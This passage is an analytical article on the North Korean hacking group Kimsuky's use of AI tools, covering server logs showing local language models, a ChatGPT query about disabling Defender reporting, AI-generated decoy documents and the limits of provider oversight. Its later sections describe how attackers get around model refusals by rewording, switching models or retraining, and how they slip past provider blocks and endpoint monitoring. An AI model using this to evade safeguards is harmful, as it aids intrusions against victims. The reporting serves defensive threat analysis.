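People have long spotted phishing by its clumsy translation, poor formatting and spelling mistakes. In August 2026 Genians wrote that generative AI was rapidly making these clues less reliable, and that organisations should stop judging messages by their content and watch what programs do instead. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does this by monitoring programs on a computer and flagging suspicious sequences of actions.

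Each step in the July attack, from unzipping the shortcut to downloading files with PowerShell, could have been harmless on its own, but opening a draft document should rarely trigger all of them on an office computer. The sequence also stays the same no matter how good the forgery is or how thoroughly the attackers scramble their commands.

Examining the picture could not have prevented the infection, since the shortcut had to run before the picture arrived.

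Genians also sells EDR. Its press release called the company South Korea's "No. 1" provider of such software and presented the findings as support for its own product, and the conclusion of its September 2025 report is mostly a walkthrough of that product's screens. Genians did not compare EDR with cheaper measures, such as preventing staff from running shortcut files out of downloaded archives, which would have stopped this attack at the first step.

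Attackers can adapt to behaviour monitoring as well. In May 2026 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported in *Kimsuky targets organizations with PebbleDash-based tools*, published on Securelist, that the group had installed Visual Studio Code, a popular program for writing software, and used its remote-access feature to control victims' computers. Kaspersky suspected that the attackers chose it because security products were less likely to detect it than a purpose-built backdoor. Many programmers use the same feature at work, so monitoring software has to distinguish an intruder's session from an employee's.

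### AI tools on an attack server

Genians' August 2026 report contains the most detailed evidence of Kimsuky's interest in AI. Genians analysts spent months studying logs from a command server that the attackers also used to develop malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI.

The people behind this server may not be the people who sent the ID card email. Genians attributed the activity to Kimsuky partly because the malware disguised files the same way as in a campaign Genians had reported in 2024. The attribution did not rest on any link to the card. If APT37 sent the card, as some of the later evidence suggests, the server is evidence about a different group. There is good evidence that the operator was North Korean, though. The attackers typed *rochul* for "exposure", where a South Korean would write *nochul*, and they kept such spellings even when they corrected their typing.

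The attackers had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs that run language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) on a user's own computer. Ollama creates a pair of key files when first started, and Genians found both, so the attackers had at least launched it.

GPT4All's folder contained a database that the program creates when a user sets up document search. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a chosen collection of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer based on them. A spy with thousands of stolen emails could ask which of them discuss a particular meeting. Genians raised this possibility but did not identify the documents that had been connected, so the attackers might have been testing the feature on something harmless.

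The server also held copies of Whisper, OpenAI's freely available speech-to-text model, and a Korean tutorial on using it. The attackers had collected software components for adding language models to their own programs, including some for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps. Genians found no training data or newly trained models, and concluded that the attackers were learning to use existing AI and had not begun to build their own.

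The clearest record of actual use is a question to ChatGPT. Someone typed a sentence in Korean asking how to turn off the "Report" feature in Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, and translated it into English with Google Translate. The logs then recorded a paste and the Enter key in a browser window titled "ChatGPT". This is more direct evidence than the ID card picture's metadata because Genians could follow the person's actions rather than only examine a finished file.

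A second text is a request to search some material thoroughly for cryptocurrency wallet details, Gmail passwords and other personal information, with a polite plea not to do it carelessly. Genians thought it would suit a chatbot but found no record that anyone had submitted it to one.

As with the July files, outsiders have to rely on Genians for these findings. AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) noted that nobody could independently verify them.

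### Signs of AI in code and decoys

Two other security companies reported signs in 2026 that Kimsuky had used AI to write malware, both based on the style of the code. Kaspersky examined HelloDoor, a simple backdoor first identified in August 2025. It was written in Rust, a programming language the group had rarely used. Its debugging messages contained emojis, which language models often add but malware authors seldom do. The messages also contained misspellings such as "decrytion failed", so Kaspersky thought a person had probably written some of the text.

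On 20 August 2026 the South Korean company Enki White Hat published similar evidence about a malicious Chrome extension that copied victims' Gmail messages. Its report, *Inside Kimsuky's Abuse of Legitimate Remote Control Tools Across Northeast Asia*, describes detailed Korean comments, debugging text and emojis throughout the code.

Style alone is weak evidence of AI use, because careful programmers also write comments. Check Point Research made this point about malware from Konni, another group linked to North Korea, but it also found a comment explaining where to put "your permanent project UUID" (an identification code). This is stronger evidence, because a programmer is unlikely to write such an instruction for themselves, while a chatbot would write it for a user. Kaspersky and ENKI did not report evidence as strong, though the emojis make their conclusions plausible.

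AI may have helped Kimsuky write a new version of the mail-stealing extension, but the group had used the technique before. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Volexity had already found Kimsuky using an extension called Sharpext to take messages from Gmail and AOL accounts. South Korean and German intelligence agencies warned about the method in 2023. Asia Business Daily's *Clicking 'Google Sync' Led to Smartphone Hacking... North Korea's KimSuki Hacking Method* explained that such an extension could read a victim's email in real time without the password.

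Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, published on 7 September 2026, covers 13 malicious shortcut files collected in mid-August and 29 decoy files that analysts downloaded from the attackers' GitHub pages. Many of the decoys were copies under different names, which left 11 distinct documents about subjects such as insurance premiums, interest payments and business loans. The metadata named four different programs.

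| Program named in the metadata | Documents | Created in 2026 (UTC) | Signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| opencode | 4 PDFs | 16 August, all at 03:00:00 | The program's name and unfilled placeholders |
| Chrome, running without a visible window | 4 PDFs | 10 August, within about 18 minutes | Repeated wording, but no AI tool named |
| Microsoft Excel | 2 spreadsheets | 18 August, about two minutes apart | None reported |
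| Adobe Illustrator | 1 PDF | 3 April | None reported |

Opencode is an AI coding agent, a program that writes code and creates files from a user's description. This kind of metadata is easy to fake, but the text of the notices supports it. Genians counted nine "(placeholder)" marks in the notices, on figures such as a 14-day payment grace period. The model had apparently made these figures up, and nobody had replaced them.

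It also argued that AI had probably written the four Chrome documents, some of which were more than 80% identical. That is possible, but swapping a few words in an ordinary template would produce the same result, and businesses use Chrome to print invoices from templates. The documents show that the attackers automated their work, but only the opencode files show that they used AI to do it.

The traces of opencode were in the decoys that some of the 13 malicious files downloaded. The Korea Times' *NK hacking group Kimsuky used AI coding agents to create decoys* (2026) mistakenly reported that they were in the malicious files themselves. It also reported that Genians had never before detected Kimsuky using a coding agent in an attack. Genians had found Cursor, another AI coding tool, on the attackers' systems a month earlier, so the new finding in September was a coding agent's output in the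 decoys.

### How much AI adds

OpenAI and Genians have drawn different conclusions about what AI does for such groups. OpenAI wrote in its full threat report for October 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that the hackers and scammers it had banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working and had not designed new ones around it. Genians wrote in August 2026 that it had observed "a consistent process of capability development". Both have a commercial interest in their conclusions, because OpenAI would prefer not to have given hackers new abilities and Genians sells protection against hackers.

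The attacks mostly support OpenAI's view. Genians acknowledged that Kimsuky's ways of getting into computers had barely changed, and the September shortcuts had the same false file description as the earlier ones. Three of the 13 showed the victim a file containing only the word "error", because the attackers had left out the command that fetched the decoy. The rest of the malware still worked, and if an attack can succeed without a decoy, a better decoy cannot add much.

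Kimsuky used to concentrate on diplomacy, security and academia, but its August 2026 decoys targeted people in finance, business and retail. AI would make such a change easier by reducing the time needed to write a believable notice for an unfamiliar industry, though Genians did not show that AI caused this one.

The argument that the group was building a lasting AI capability depends on its preparations. The attackers compared three programs for running models and collected components for C#, a programming language they already used for their tools. People do not usually go to this trouble for a few phishing emails. But Genians described the work as research and reported no case in which the group had used document search or speech-to-text on stolen material.

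Using AI to sort stolen files would be hard to detect because it happens on the attackers' computers after the theft, whereas a phishing email reaches a victim, who may pass it to a security company. Kimsuky steals correspondence, and reading it all may well be the slow part of its work. AI could therefore make the group much better at spying even if its emails and malware stayed the same, so the lack of novelty in its attacks is only weak evidence that this has not happened.

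Other hackers have gone further. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) describes an attack in the first half of the year in which an AI agent did its own reconnaissance and moved between machines. In November, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reported Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group, which Google tracks as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, had exploited AI coding assistants to distribute malware to cryptocurrency organisations. The finding is not evidence about Kimsuky, but it makes it harder to assume that North Korean hackers will use AI only to produce documents.

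So far, the documented benefit to Kimsuky is that AI helps it produce decoys, and probably some code, faster. The server logs are a good reason to expect further benefits, but they do not show that the group has achieved any.

### Models on the attackers' own computers

OpenAI can intervene because every request to ChatGPT passes through its servers. It can block a request, record it, notice a pattern across several conversations and close the account.

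None of this applies to a model that runs on the attackers' own machine. They can download a model such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen and run it with a program such as Ollama, without an internet connection if necessary. The developer has no account to ban, receives no record of the conversation, and cannot take the downloaded model back. The model may still refuse some requests, since its developer can train it to, but the attackers can try as many wordings as they like without anyone noticing, switch to a more compliant model, or retrain the model to stop refusing.

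Running a model locally also gives spies privacy, because stolen documents stay on their own computers instead of going to an American company, as they do with ChatGPT.

Bans by one provider can also lead people to switch to another. OpenAI noted in October 2025 that the groups it disrupted were increasingly using several models, and gave the example of Chinese-speaking hackers who used ChatGPT to research what they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

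Kimsuky's operators were still using commercial services too. The logs that revealed the local models also recorded the question about Microsoft Defender, which someone asked ChatGPT even though OpenAI blocks access from North Korea. The operators also had a VPN, which can hide a user's location. Providers may learn about the attackers as long as they keep using these services. The user of one account banned in February 2025 was debugging code for Apple computers and revealed web addresses where the attackers stored programs that security companies apparently did not yet know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now detect the files.
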